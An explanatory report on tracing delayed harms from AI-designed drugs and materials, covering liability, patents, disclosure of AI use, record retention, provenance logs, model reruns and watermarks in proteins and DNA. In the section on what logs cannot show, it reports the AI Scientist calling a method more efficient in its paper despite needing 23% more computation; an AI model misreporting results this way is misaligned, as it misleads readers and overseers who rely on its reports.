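Imagine that in 2045 a European patient develops liver failure after years on a drug first sold in 2030. A small AI company designed the molecule using a toxicity model that it licensed from a software developer, and a large drug maker tested and sold the pill. The patient could try to sue all three companies, but they would contest different links:

| Defendant | What the patient would have to prove | What the defendant would probably argue |
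|---|---|---|
| Drug maker | The drug was defective and caused the liver failure | Something else caused it, or nobody could have discovered the hazard in time |
| Design firm | The firm also counts as a manufacturer of the drug | Another company developed the finished pill and put it on the market |
| Model developer | The software was defective, and its error led to the injury | Chemists made the decisions, and later tests should have caught the hazard |

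A patient suing the drug maker would not need to prove that AI played any part. Under the directive, the maker is liable for a defective pill whether a chemist or a model chose the molecule. American claims over missing warnings also usually depend on what the seller knew or should have known, not on who designed the drug. In the invented liver case from earlier, the evidence met the civil standard for the claim about the drug but not for the claim about the AI contribution, so a sensible lawyer would sue the maker without claiming that AI contributed.

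The design firm has a strong defence because a company is not liable if it proves that it did not put the product on the market. A patient might reply that the directive defines a manufacturer as anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces" a product. That argument would be stronger against a firm that developed the finished pill than against one that only supplied a promising compound.

Suing the model developer would be harder still. Software now counts as a product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer. But a component must be integrated into the product or connected to it, and a toxicity model is not part of the pill. The patient would therefore have to argue that the model was itself a defective product and caused the injury. According to the blog KI-Codex, the directive treats information differently from software, so an AI system's output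 is not a product, although a bad output can be a sign that the software is defective. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, an exclusion that would cover many academic toxicity models.

Liability might be different for materials. The directive's definition of a product includes a "digital manufacturing file", which lets a machine make an object automatically. If an AI company sold a file for 3D printing a part and the part broke because of its design, the company would be much easier to sue than one that had suggested a molecule to a team of chemists.

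Some lawyers would rather focus on how the developers behaved. An article on the legal website Lawfare objects that product liability concentrates on the software's features and plays down the developers' conduct. A negligence claim would expose more of what went wrong, but the patient would have to prove the AI link and also show that the developer had been careless, for instance by selling a model for a type of compound without ever testing it on that type.

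An AI record could still be useful evidence in a case against the drug maker. If a log showed that the model had predicted liver damage and the team had ignored the prediction, the patient could use it to show what the company knew, as the asbestos workers used the executives' letters. If the log showed a confident prediction that the drug was safe, it might help the company instead, though it would not prove that the hazard was undiscoverable.

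The drug maker has the strongest reason to investigate the model, because after paying the patient, the company may want to recover its losses from the model's developer. Its ability to do so will depend largely on their contract, and many software contracts cap the supplier's liability. Companies often settle such disputes in private arbitration. So a court could order compensation for thousands of patients without anyone outside the two companies learning that an AI model had made the mistake, or which other drugs the model had helped to design.

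## What existing records say about the AI's part

An investigator trying in 2040 to learn what an AI system did in 2026 would probably start with patents and scientific papers, because both are public and permanent. For a drug as well publicised as rentosertib, these would outline the AI's contribution. They would seldom show which version of a model the company used, what else the model proposed, or what it predicted about toxicity. Companies hold those details in their own files, which few laws require them to keep for long.

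### Patents that list only people

Insilico Medicine has two US patents on rentosertib. One claims a family of compounds that includes the drug, and the other claims methods of using a similar family to inhibit a kinase, a type of enzyme that includes TNIK. The law firm Steptoe points out that both patents list only human inventors.

Insilico's scientists described a much larger role for the AI in *Nature Biotechnology*. They used the company's PandaOmics software to look for new targets against fibrosis, and it ranked TNIK first among kinases. A second system, Chemistry42, then ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules. People chose which pocket of TNIK the molecule should fit and added a requirement that narrowed the results. The work took about 18 months, from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug.

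The patents and the paper can both be accurate, because US law allows only people to be inventors. The leading case is *Thaler v. Vidal*. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and said his AI system DABUS had invented both without him. The patent office rejected the applications because he had named no human inventor. The federal appeals court for patent cases agreed in 2022, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court left open whether people can patent inventions they made with an AI system's help.

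In February 2024 the patent office told examiners to check whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention, using the courts' test for joint inventors. It withdrew this guidance in November 2025 and now describes AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors", much like laboratory equipment. Because an AI system cannot be a joint inventor, the office no longer applies that test when one person works with an AI. It asks only whether the person had a complete idea of the invention, definite enough for someone with ordinary skill to carry it out. According to Steptoe, no court or agency has said how much of a molecule's design must take place in a person's mind.

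A company could lose a valuable patent if a court decided that the AI, and not the company's scientists, had conceived the molecule. Patent owners can usually correct a mistaken list of inventors, but this company would have no person to add and could not add the AI. In April 2026 the same appeals court held that a patent is invalid if its list of inventors is wrong and cannot be corrected. Companies therefore have a strong reason to record what their scientists contributed, and some reason to play down what the AI did.

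There is no direct evidence that companies have left AI out of their records for this reason. Insilico has publicized its use of AI, perhaps because investors like AI-designed drugs. *From Prompt to Drug* notes that the company published papers on rentosertib's target, design and clinical trials, and recommends that other research groups also publish at every stage. A company that used AI for one step and did not advertise it would have less to gain from being this open.

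### Records that patent law encourages

The same rules also lead companies to document who did what. In *Navigating the USPTO's AI inventorship guidance in AI-driven drug discovery* (2025), Insilico's general counsel, Joanna Wang, describes a system of detailed logs or memos that record each team member's decisions and contributions. The paper discusses the 2024 guidance, but companies still have to show that a person conceived the invention.

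Some of these records could help trace a harm. Wang explains that Chemistry42 produced a varied set of candidates and scientists had to decide which to make and test. To prove this, a company would need to keep some record of the rejected candidates, and an investigator would need that record too.

Patents also give companies a reason to keep the records for a long time. A US patent normally lasts 20 years from the application date, and its owner can claim damages for infringements up to six years before it sues. Proof of who invented the drug could therefore matter for about 26 years.

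The records may be incomplete. In Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* (2026), three patent specialists warn that scientists routinely document laboratory work but generally have no training in recording computer workflows or the ideas they feed into an AI system. They advise anyone buying rights to an AI-designed compound to check whether the patent rests on a record of human conception or on undocumented AI output. Buyers who follow this advice will pressure small AI companies to keep better notes.

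Even excellent inventorship records would leave out some AI contributions. If a toxicity model wrongly cleared a compound and the team skipped a laboratory test, that would not affect who invented the molecule, so a patent lawyer would have no reason to ask about it. Outsiders may also be unable to see the records. In 2000 the appeals court for patent cases ruled that attorney–client privilege can protect an invention record that a company sends to its lawyers.

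German practice leaves a clearer public record. R&D World, a trade magazine, reports that Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted an application that listed Thaler as the person "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention". Thaler objects that DABUS does not work by prompting. Still, anyone reading that entry in 2040 would know that an AI system was involved and what it was called.

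### What researchers disclose in papers

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI, and that nearly all of these policies required authors to disclose their use of it. They then searched the full texts of recent papers for disclosures. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, did the same for engineering journals. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, counted disclosures in manuscripts sent to 49 medical journals of the BMJ Group. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, looked at the computer science conferences ICLR and EMNLP.

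| Study | Papers searched for disclosures | Evidence of actual AI use | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers published since 2023 | Estimated AI content about 40 times the disclosure rate in early 2025 | 0.1% overall, 0.43% in early 2025 |
| Cokyasar | 12,866 engineering articles, 2015 to 2025 | Words that AI overuses about twice as common after ChatGPT's release | 1.1% in 2024, 3.7% in 2025 |
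| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 medical manuscripts, April to November 2024 | 50% to 76% of researchers in separate surveys | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 ICLR 2026 submissions | Not measured | 64% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 accepted EMNLP 2025 papers | Not measured | 40% |

The gap between AI use and disclosure is large in the first three studies, but its exact size is uncertain. He and Bu divided the estimated proportion of AI content by the proportion of papers with a disclosure, and concluded that only one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it. Their estimate of AI content comes from word patterns across many papers and cannot show which papers used AI. In the surveys that AlFayyad and colleagues cite, researchers reported whether they used AI at all in their work, not whether they had used it for a particular manuscript.

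Disclosure seems to depend partly on how a publisher asks for it. Cokyasar found disclosures in 98 engineering articles from 2025, and 79 of them were published by Elsevier, which asks authors to include a separate declaration. Without Elsevier, the disclosure rate for that year falls from 3.7% to 1.3%. He and Bu probably found so few disclosures because their sample was mostly open-access papers and would have missed many of Elsevier's. Even when BMJ Group required every author to disclose AI use, only 5.7% of submissions did so.

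He and Bu suggest that fear of being judged may keep other authors quiet. There is some evidence for this. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale found that editors at ten cancer journals rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text more often before peer review. Those manuscripts may also have been weaker, so the finding does not prove prejudice.

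Most disclosures concern writing, so they would be of little use to someone tracing a harm. Among the ICLR papers with a disclosure, 96.5% mentioned editing the text, 16.1% mentioned code and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. In the BMJ study, 44 of the 25,114 submissions disclosed that AI had helped to collect or analyse data. Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought it much more important to disclose AI-generated data and hypotheses than help with editing. Researchers may use AI less often for data and hypotheses than for editing, so the low figures do not prove that they are hiding such use.

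Some disclosures are not specific to the paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition. The statement said that AI had played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. An investigator who relied on it might rule out an AI contribution because the authors had copied a standard text.

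These rates probably understate how often researchers report the AI contributions that matter most. When a model designs the molecule a paper is about, the authors usually describe the model in the methods section, as Insilico's scientists did. Smaller contributions are more likely to go unreported. For example, a chemist who asks a chatbot for a cheaper solvent may never mention it, although a similar manufacturing change contaminated valsartan.

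### Why the text of a paper cannot settle the matter

If the authors disclosed no AI use, an investigator could run the paper through software that estimates whether AI wrote it. The best evidence for such detectors comes from Evanko and Di Natale, whose tool flagged only 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%) from before ChatGPT's release, but 23% of those submitted in 2024. Because false alarms are so rare, a flag from this tool is good evidence that the authors used AI somewhere in the text. But it doesn't show whether the AI wrote, translated or merely edited that text.

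Some other detectors do much worse. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. Individual detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of the texts from before ChatGPT as AI-written. Professional human editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. The detectors flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When an AI model rewrote abstracts to improve the prose, they flagged 38% to 80% of the rewritten versions, depending on the detector and the period. After the team ran AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%. Detectors can therefore miss AI use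 that an author wanted to hide, and they may flag an author who only used AI for help with English.

Detection may also become harder as the texts age. Cokyasar found that "showcase", a word that AI models overuse, became 34% less common in engineering abstracts between the first and second halves of 2025, while "paradigm" became 78% more common. A detector built in 2040 to check texts from 2025 would have to recognise wording typical of models that nobody had used for years.

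Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would identify only who or what wrote the paper. A chemist might design a drug unaided and ask AI to polish the paper, or write every word of a paper about a molecule that AI designed. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, concludes that AI use has become a problem of governance rather than detection, and that the main questions are disclosure and responsibility.

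### How long the private records last

The details missing from patents and papers may still exist in private files. The table compares how long organisations keep such files with how long two harms described earlier took to appear. The latest of the Skysona blood cancers appeared nearly 8 years after treatment, and the cancers in the first DES study appeared up to 22 years after exposure. The table assumes that a drug or material enters use on the day the retention period starts. The periods in every row but the first are legal minimums.

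| Record | How long it is kept | Lasts 8 years? | Lasts 22 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to OpenAI's models through its developer service | Usually up to 30 days by default | No | No |
| Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems (EU) | 6 months | No | No |
| Drug manufacturing records (US) | 1 year after the batch expires | Rarely | No |
| Formal animal safety studies (US) | As little as 2 years after approval | No | No |
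| Technical documentation of high-risk AI systems (EU) | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Yes | No |
| Main file of a clinical trial (EU) | 25 years after the trial ends | Yes | Yes |
| Workers' exposure to toxic substances (US) | 30 years | Yes | Yes |
| Tracing of donated blood (EU) | 30 years | Yes | Yes |
| Tracing of gene therapies (EU) | 30 years after the product expires | Yes | Yes |
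| Workers' exposure to carcinogens (EU) | 40 years after exposure ends | Yes | Yes |

The records kept longest mainly show who was exposed to a product or what happened in its trials. They would help to establish the product link, but a blood bank's records or a factory's list of exposed workers would not show how the product was designed. The records closest to the AI's contribution are kept for the shortest time. Lawmakers chose retention periods of 30 or 40 years for hazards they already knew could act slowly, and even 40 years may be too short for some cases of mesothelioma.

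The two European rules on AI records would rarely apply to drug design. They cover systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and drug discovery is not on the list. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. In the United States, the rules on animal safety studies exclude early exploratory work, when a team is most likely to use a design model. A company that runs such a model on its own computers can usually decide how long to keep the logs.

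Many companies keep files longer than the law requires, especially for a product that is still on sale. But they may still not keep them long enough, as with Alcoa's missing test results for the fan disk.

A court can order a company to preserve its logs, but usually only after someone sues. In 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* was suing it over copyright. The requirement to save new logs lasted only a few months. If a harm took ten years to appear, such an order would come long after a company that keeps logs for 30 days had deleted the relevant ones.

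Drug development makes the gap even longer. Insilico had chosen rentosertib as its candidate by early 2021. If the drug went on sale in 2029 and caused a harm that took 15 years to appear, an investigator in 2044 would need records about 23 years old.

### When the model itself has gone

An investigator would need the original model to rerun it with a changed input, and commercial models seldom stay available long enough. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, about 16 months after launch. Both companies announce retirements in advance, but a few months' warning doesn't help if no one has discovered the harm yet.

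A developer can withdraw a model and still keep its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete them. OpenAI and Google had made no comparable public promise at that time. Anthropic's promise does not give outside investigators access to the weights or cover what would happen to the weights if the company closed.

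Models with downloadable weights are more likely to remain available, because anyone can keep a copy. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the drug company Recursion released in 2025, predicts how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. If a drug company recorded that it had used the public version, an investigator could probably still find that version in 2040. But companies often retrain such models on their own confidential data, and the public copy would not include those changes.

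Small drug-discovery companies may no longer exist when delayed harms are investigated. BenevolentAI, which searched its knowledge graph and proposed baricitinib for COVID-19, left the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2025 and merged into a private company. Its letter to *The Lancet* explains what the search was for and will still be in libraries in 2040. To repeat the search, an investigator would need the knowledge graph as it stood in early 2020, and no law requires the company's new owner to keep that version.

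## Experiments on recording and recovering the AI's part

Researchers have begun to test two ways of getting better evidence than ordinary company files provide. Software can record what an AI system does while a team is working, or an investigator can try to recover that information later from a preserved model or the product itself. Both mainly help with the AI link, the last of the three links between a harm and an AI contribution. Nearly all the tests have used fresh records or new designs, but an investigator might need the evidence twenty years later.

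### Recording who did what

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for such records. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) explains that PROV describes the history of a result in terms of entities, activities and agents. Entities are things such as files, activities are events that use or produce them, and agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible.

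Suppose a chemist runs a toxicity model on a compound, and a project leader then cancels a laboratory test because of the result. A PROV record might contain these links:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity check, 3 March 2027 (activity) | used | Structure of compound 417 (entity) |
| Toxicity check (activity) | used | Toxicity model, version 2.1 (entity) |
| Toxicity check (activity) | wasAssociatedWith | Chemist (agent) |
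| Prediction of low liver risk (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Toxicity check (activity) |
| Project review, 10 March 2027 (activity) | used | Prediction of low liver risk (entity) |
| Project review (activity) | wasAssociatedWith | Project leader (agent) |
| Memo cancelling the liver test (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Project review (activity) |

An investigator who found the memo in 2045 could follow the links back to the model version. Following the links from version 2.1 to every prediction it made would help find other products with the same fault.

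Someone might alter the record later, perhaps after patients have started to sue. A hash chain can reveal this. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different code. In a chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

hash *n* = H(record *n*, hash *n* − 1)

If somebody changed the third of ten records, the third hash and the seven after it would no longer match. A company that held the only copy could recalculate the whole chain, so it has to give the latest hash to an outsider from time to time. In 1995 the company Surety began printing its hashes in *The New York Times*, where anyone could check them years later. Hashing methods become weaker with age. SHA-1 dates from 1995, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. But that attack only helps someone who prepares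 both files in advance, and an archive can add hashes made with newer methods as the old ones weaken.

A hash can show that a file has changed, but it cannot restore the original. Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, report that one of their protocol documents did not match the hash stored with the results, and that they could not recover the original. Other records confirmed eight of the nine settings the document governed. For the ninth, they had to rely on the default value in their code.

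### How much detailed records add

*CreditMap*, by Bansal and Gangwani, describes a tool that intercepts a researcher's requests to a language model and adds them to a PROV record protected by a hash chain. The tool distinguishes nine kinds of AI contribution. In 45 research sessions, it captured an average of 6.7 different roles per session, compared with 4.7 under CRediT, the standard list journals use to credit human authors for work such as "methodology".

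They then took 250 questions about provenance with known answers and tested how many each kind of record could answer:

| Record available | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Full CreditMap record | 94% |
| Roles and a timeline | 72% |
| Roles only | 68% |
| CRediT roles | 18% |
| A statement of whether AI was used | 0% |

The last row is discouraging because many papers contain only a short statement of this kind. The test probably favours CreditMap, since its developers designed both the record and the test. They also report that the record made reviewers trust a paper more, but the reviewers were language models.

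Knowing which suggestions a team rejected would help in tracing a harm. In *TRACE*, Muellerklein describes a tool that records who proposed each decision, whether anyone had asked for the proposal, and whether it was accepted, revised or rejected. In five projects at the University of California, Berkeley, 74% of contributions were work that a person directed and the AI carried out. People corrected or overrode the AI's work in just over 12% of cases. The projects were in fields such as environmental policy and linguistics, so the figures may not apply to chemistry.

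In some research systems, many AI agents divide up the work and keep their own records. In a demonstration run, *Clarus* (2026) could trace a claim to the phase, task and agent that produced it. However, the system divided credit based partly on the agents' reports of their own contributions, and an investigator would want to check those reports.

A team without special software may still have saved its conversations with a chatbot. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) presents a method for identifying the points in a finished conversation where the research changed direction. For each point, the method gives the decisive quotation and lists what the person and the AI contributed. It could also work on old conversations if they were saved.

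### Connecting a claim to its evidence

A PROV record can show that an AI agent opened a paper before it wrote that a compound was safe, but not whether the paper supported the claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, therefore propose four measures for research agents:

- Provenance coverage: the share of claims that a reader can trace through every step to a source.
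- Provenance soundness: the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency: the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort: the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the first three measures with an invented report that makes three claims from four sources. An agent that goes straight from sources to claims scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency, while one that records its intermediate reasoning scores 1 on all three. They did not apply the measures to a working agent or time any experts, so it is unclear how well real systems would do.

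High scores would help an investigator establish what evidence a safety claim was based on when the team accepted it, but the claim could still be false. A 1985 report on terfenadine, for example, could have cited its sources perfectly and still missed the drug's danger to the heart.

### What a complete log cannot show

Even a log of every action may not explain why a model produced a particular output. Rasheed and colleagues discuss the AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. In one project, its goal was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. The new method was more accurate but needed 23% more computation, and the system still described it as more efficient in its paper. Outside evaluators who spent hours going through the code and logs could see what the system had run, but not why it had treated the result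 as a success. Asking the model for its reasons would not settle the question, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

Logs are also weak evidence of whether a person relied on the AI. A log might show that a chemist had a prediction open for an hour, but the chemist could still have rejected it. Another chemist might accept a prediction in five seconds without checking it. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing with AI, reports a similar limit in its measure of how much a person and an AI worked on each part of a picture. The measure summarises recorded activity and does not show how much either contributed creatively. A log would be more informative if the chemist had written down a choice before seeing the prediction.

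People can also use AI outside the log, for example by asking a chatbot on their own phone. In *Beyond 'We Used ChatGPT'*, Mohiyeddini (2026) proposes a standard "passport" for recording AI use in research but accepts that no such record can prevent deliberate misconduct.

### Running the model again

If the original model is still available, an investigator can give it the same inputs and see what it produces. Correcting one input, such as a faulty measurement, could also show what the model would have proposed without the error. This comparison is some of the most direct evidence available on what would have happened otherwise.

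Rerunning works best for models that make predictions. A toxicity model with the same weights and inputs should give almost the same score each time. Models that design molecules usually involve random sampling, so the investigator would have to run them many times. If a compound appeared in 30 of 1,000 runs, the model had about a 3% chance of proposing it in any one run. If it never appeared, the chance could still be as high as 0.3%, so the model could not be ruled out as the source. A team that ran the model 5,000 times would have had a 99% chance of seeing the compound at least once, even if the chance per run was only 0.1%.

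A language model can give different answers to the same request even with its random choices turned off. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times this way and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in groups of varying size, which changed the order in which it added numbers. Computers round as they calculate, so the order can slightly change the total, and a tiny difference can change the next word. After the team rewrote the software to keep the order constant, all 1,000 answers were the same. An investigator would therefore need the original software and settings as well as the model.

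Old software can be hard to run. In a challenge organised by Nicolas Rougier and Konrad Hinsen, scientists tried to rerun the code behind their own papers from at least ten years earlier. They proposed 43 papers and completed reports on 28. They may just have run out of time for some of the others. The challenge is one of the few tests to cover a period long enough to matter for delayed harms, but it involved ordinary scientific programs, and the people who had written them were available to help.

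Missing inputs are another problem, as with BenevolentAI's knowledge graph from early 2020. The difficulty is greatest for agents that search the web or use other programs. Rasheed and colleagues note that an agent may make different choices when someone repeats its steps, and each choice affects what it does next.

### Watermarks in proteins and DNA

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model puts into its output. If an AI system designed a protein drug or a gene therapy, a watermark might identify the system from the product itself, even after the company's files disappeared. Its usefulness would depend on where the pattern is.

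*FoldMark* (2024) proposes that models that generate protein structures put a watermark in the predicted structure, a file that gives the position of each atom. To identify one user among many, a watermark has to carry a code, and a decoder has to read every bit of it correctly. A 16-bit code, for example, could distinguish 65,536 users. If a decoder read each bit correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would read the whole code correctly in 85% of structures. At 90% per bit, that would fall to 19%.

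*MARCO* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a 64-bit code. The researchers tested it on six protein models and detected it in every unedited structure, and more than 99% of the time after they cut off 30% of the protein or added random noise to the positions. Their test requires only 44 of the 64 bits to match, which would happen by chance about once in 540 structures. An investigator checking one protein against the codes of 200 models would therefore have about a 31% chance of at least one false match.

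These structural watermarks may not survive in the drug itself, because a real protein folds according to its sequence of amino acids, not the positions in a computer file. Chen and colleagues report that their watermark has very little effect on the sequence. This helps to preserve the design, but the protein in a patient's syringe would probably contain little or none of the code, so an investigator would need the design file.

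A watermark in the sequence would be part of the physical protein. *Enhancing privacy in biosecurity with watermarked protein design* describes a way to add one as a model selects from the 20 standard amino acids. On 30 September 2026, Google DeepMind announced methods for marking both sequences and structures. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) presents them as a way to strengthen biosecurity and scientific integrity. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*, reports that the marked proteins matched unmarked ones in laboratory tests on three targets. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the watermark can be verified in the manufactured protein.

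The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, calls SynthID Bio a "technical proof-of-concept" in *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. Chen and colleagues, whose own method competes with SynthID Bio, say it cannot carry a multi-bit code. If they are right, it could show that a protein came from a watermarked model, but not which version or customer was involved.

### What happens after editing

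Companies usually modify an AI-designed protein before selling it, for instance to make it more stable. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* warns that such changes may damage a watermark. It also notes that many design tools are open source, which would let users remove the watermarking step.

Provatas and colleagues measured the effect of editing on watermarked DNA. The two models they studied write DNA six letters at a time. For each possible six-letter block, a secret key and the previous four blocks determine a series of ones and zeros, and the software makes blocks with more ones slightly more likely. A detector with the key counts the ones. In unmarked DNA, about half the digits should be ones, and about 56% is enough for detection even in the shortest stretch the detector examines.

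The detector found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, and fewer than 1% of the unmarked ones set it off. The team then made random changes to the marked sequences, each 3,072 letters long:

| Edits per 100 letters | Found after replacing letters | Found after inserting or deleting letters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 93% to 94% |
| 10 | 19% to 20% | 5% to 6% |

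Manufacturers often make larger changes than this. Several three-letter "words" of DNA can specify the same amino acid, and manufacturers swap them so that cells produce more of a protein. These swaps could easily change more than a tenth of the letters and erase the watermark. *Securing the Language of Life* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible solution called CentralMark, which carries the watermark over from the DNA to the protein. Its detection score was above 0.85 on a scale where 1 means no missed watermarks and no false alarms. That is good for research, but an investigator would want fewer errors before blaming a model.

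Ageing alone should do little damage to a watermark in a gene therapy that inserts DNA into a patient's cells. A human blood stem cell gains roughly 20 mutations a year among its about six billion DNA letters. The chance that at least one falls within a 3,000-letter insertion over 20 years is about 1 in 5,000. If such a patient developed leukaemia, doctors could in principle read the watermark from the cancer cells. The watermark and the position of the insertion would together support both the product link and the AI link. But this is only a calculation, since Provatas and colleagues tested sequences on a computer, not in cells.

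Their detector does not need the original model, so it can still be used after the developer has retired that model. It does need the secret key. The key takes up almost no space, but somebody has to keep it for decades and know which model it belongs to. A watermark identifies only the model that wrote the sequence, not a separate model that wrongly predicted the sequence to be safe.

### Identifying the laboratory

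Engineered DNA can also contain unintended clues to which laboratory made it, because laboratories tend to reuse favourite parts and methods. *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo, Soares and Marques, 2021) describes a classifier trained to recognise these habits in plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. The correct laboratory was among the classifier's top ten candidates 90% of the time, or 76% when it was trained on only a tenth of the sequences.

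*Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod et al., 2021) reports on a public competition to build such classifiers. The best entries beat earlier models by ten percentage points, both at ranking the right laboratory first and at ranking it in the top ten. They were also much better at confidently ruling laboratories out, which could save investigators considerable time.

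A list of ten laboratories can guide an investigation, but it is weak evidence of which one made the DNA. If DNA of unknown origin were found in a patient, the classifier could help establish the product link by suggesting who had made it. It could help with the AI link only indirectly, by suggesting whose records to search. The classifier cannot identify a company whose designs were never in its training data, and its accuracy may fall as laboratories change their methods. If many laboratories use the same design model, their DNA may become harder to tell apart.

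### Why pills and alloys are harder to mark

All these watermarks rely on many small choices between options that work about equally well. A 3,072-letter sequence gives a model 512 such choices. But the drug molecule in an ordinary pill has perhaps 20 to 40 non-hydrogen atoms, and changing any of them can change what the drug does.

Suppose a developer watermarked its model's output by using a secret key to divide all possible molecules into two equal groups and making the model favour the first. A single drug from the first group would be almost no evidence that the model had proposed it, because half of all unmarked drugs would be in that group too. But if an investigator had a list of 1,000 candidates and 600 were in the first group, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, since an unmarked list would normally have between about 470 and 530. The watermark could therefore help to identify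 the model behind an old list of candidates.

A model could hide a code in the exact percentages of an alloy recipe, such as 5.37% zinc instead of 5.4%, but a factory that aims only for the specified range would not preserve the extra digit. The usual specification for the aircraft alloy 7075, for example, allows anything from 5.1% to 6.1% zinc. Concrete varies even more from one batch to the next.

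Manufacturers could instead add a physical tag to their products. FDA guidance from 2011 covers inks, pigments and flavourings that help distinguish genuine pills from counterfeits. A patient who falls ill ten years after treatment will seldom have any pills left to test. A tag in an alloy or a concrete floor would still be there, but it could be traced to an AI model only if somebody had kept a record connecting the two.

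## Who monitors for delayed harms today

Records and watermarks are useful only after somebody has noticed a harm. Governments divide monitoring by type of product, and most of their laws require companies to report harms they learn about but not to look for delayed ones. The table lists the main duties in the United States and the European Union (EU).

| Type of product | Who must report or watch | For how long | Do regulators ask about AI in the design work? |
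|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The company holding the approval, and drug regulators | While the approval lasts; up to 15 years per patient for some gene therapies | Only if AI produced evidence for the regulator |
| Medical devices | Manufacturers, regulators and, in the US, hospitals | No fixed end for reports; follow-up studies that the FDA orders usually last up to 3 years | Only if the device itself contains AI |
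| Industrial chemicals | Companies that make, import or sell them | No fixed end | Only if a prediction replaces a safety test (EU) |
| Consumer products | Makers, importers and sellers | No fixed end | No |
| Construction materials | Usually nobody after installation, though bridges are an exception | EU makers keep technical files for 10 years | No |
| AI systems | Developers of certain systems and models | No fixed end | They ask about the model, but not which products it helped to design |

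### Medicines

Drug companies have the most extensive duties. Besides sending the FDA individual reports of serious reactions, they must summarise a new drug's safety every three months for three years and then once a year. The EU's standard schedule starts at every six months and slows to every three years. The summaries therefore become less frequent at about the time slow harms would begin to appear, although companies must still report individual serious reactions promptly.

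These duties may end before a harm appears. If a company gives up its European licence for a drug, EU guidance only encourages it to keep collecting reports of side effects, citing delayed reactions as a reason. The FDA also searches insurance claims through its Sentinel system, but few patients stay in those records long enough for a slow-developing cancer to show up.

Regulators ask about AI mainly when a company uses it to produce evidence for them. The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but excludes drug discovery. It recommends that companies define the question a model helps to answer, assess the risk of a wrong answer, and document how they built and tested the model, with more detail when the risk is higher.

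The draft's recommendations would therefore apply to a toxicity model if a company submitted its prediction in place of an animal study, but not if chemists used the same prediction only to decide which of 1,000 molecules to make. Choosing a target and designing a molecule also count as discovery, so the draft leaves out the two steps in which AI can give a drug a harmful property from the start.

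The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft. A mid-2026 version of its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still called the guidance a draft, and an overview of AI resources published on 16 November (FDA, 2026) announced no final version. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that in July the agency's drug centre added guidance on AI software in manufacturing and clinical trials to its plans for the year. Staff changes may slow the work. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists the commissioner and the chief AI officer among recent departures.

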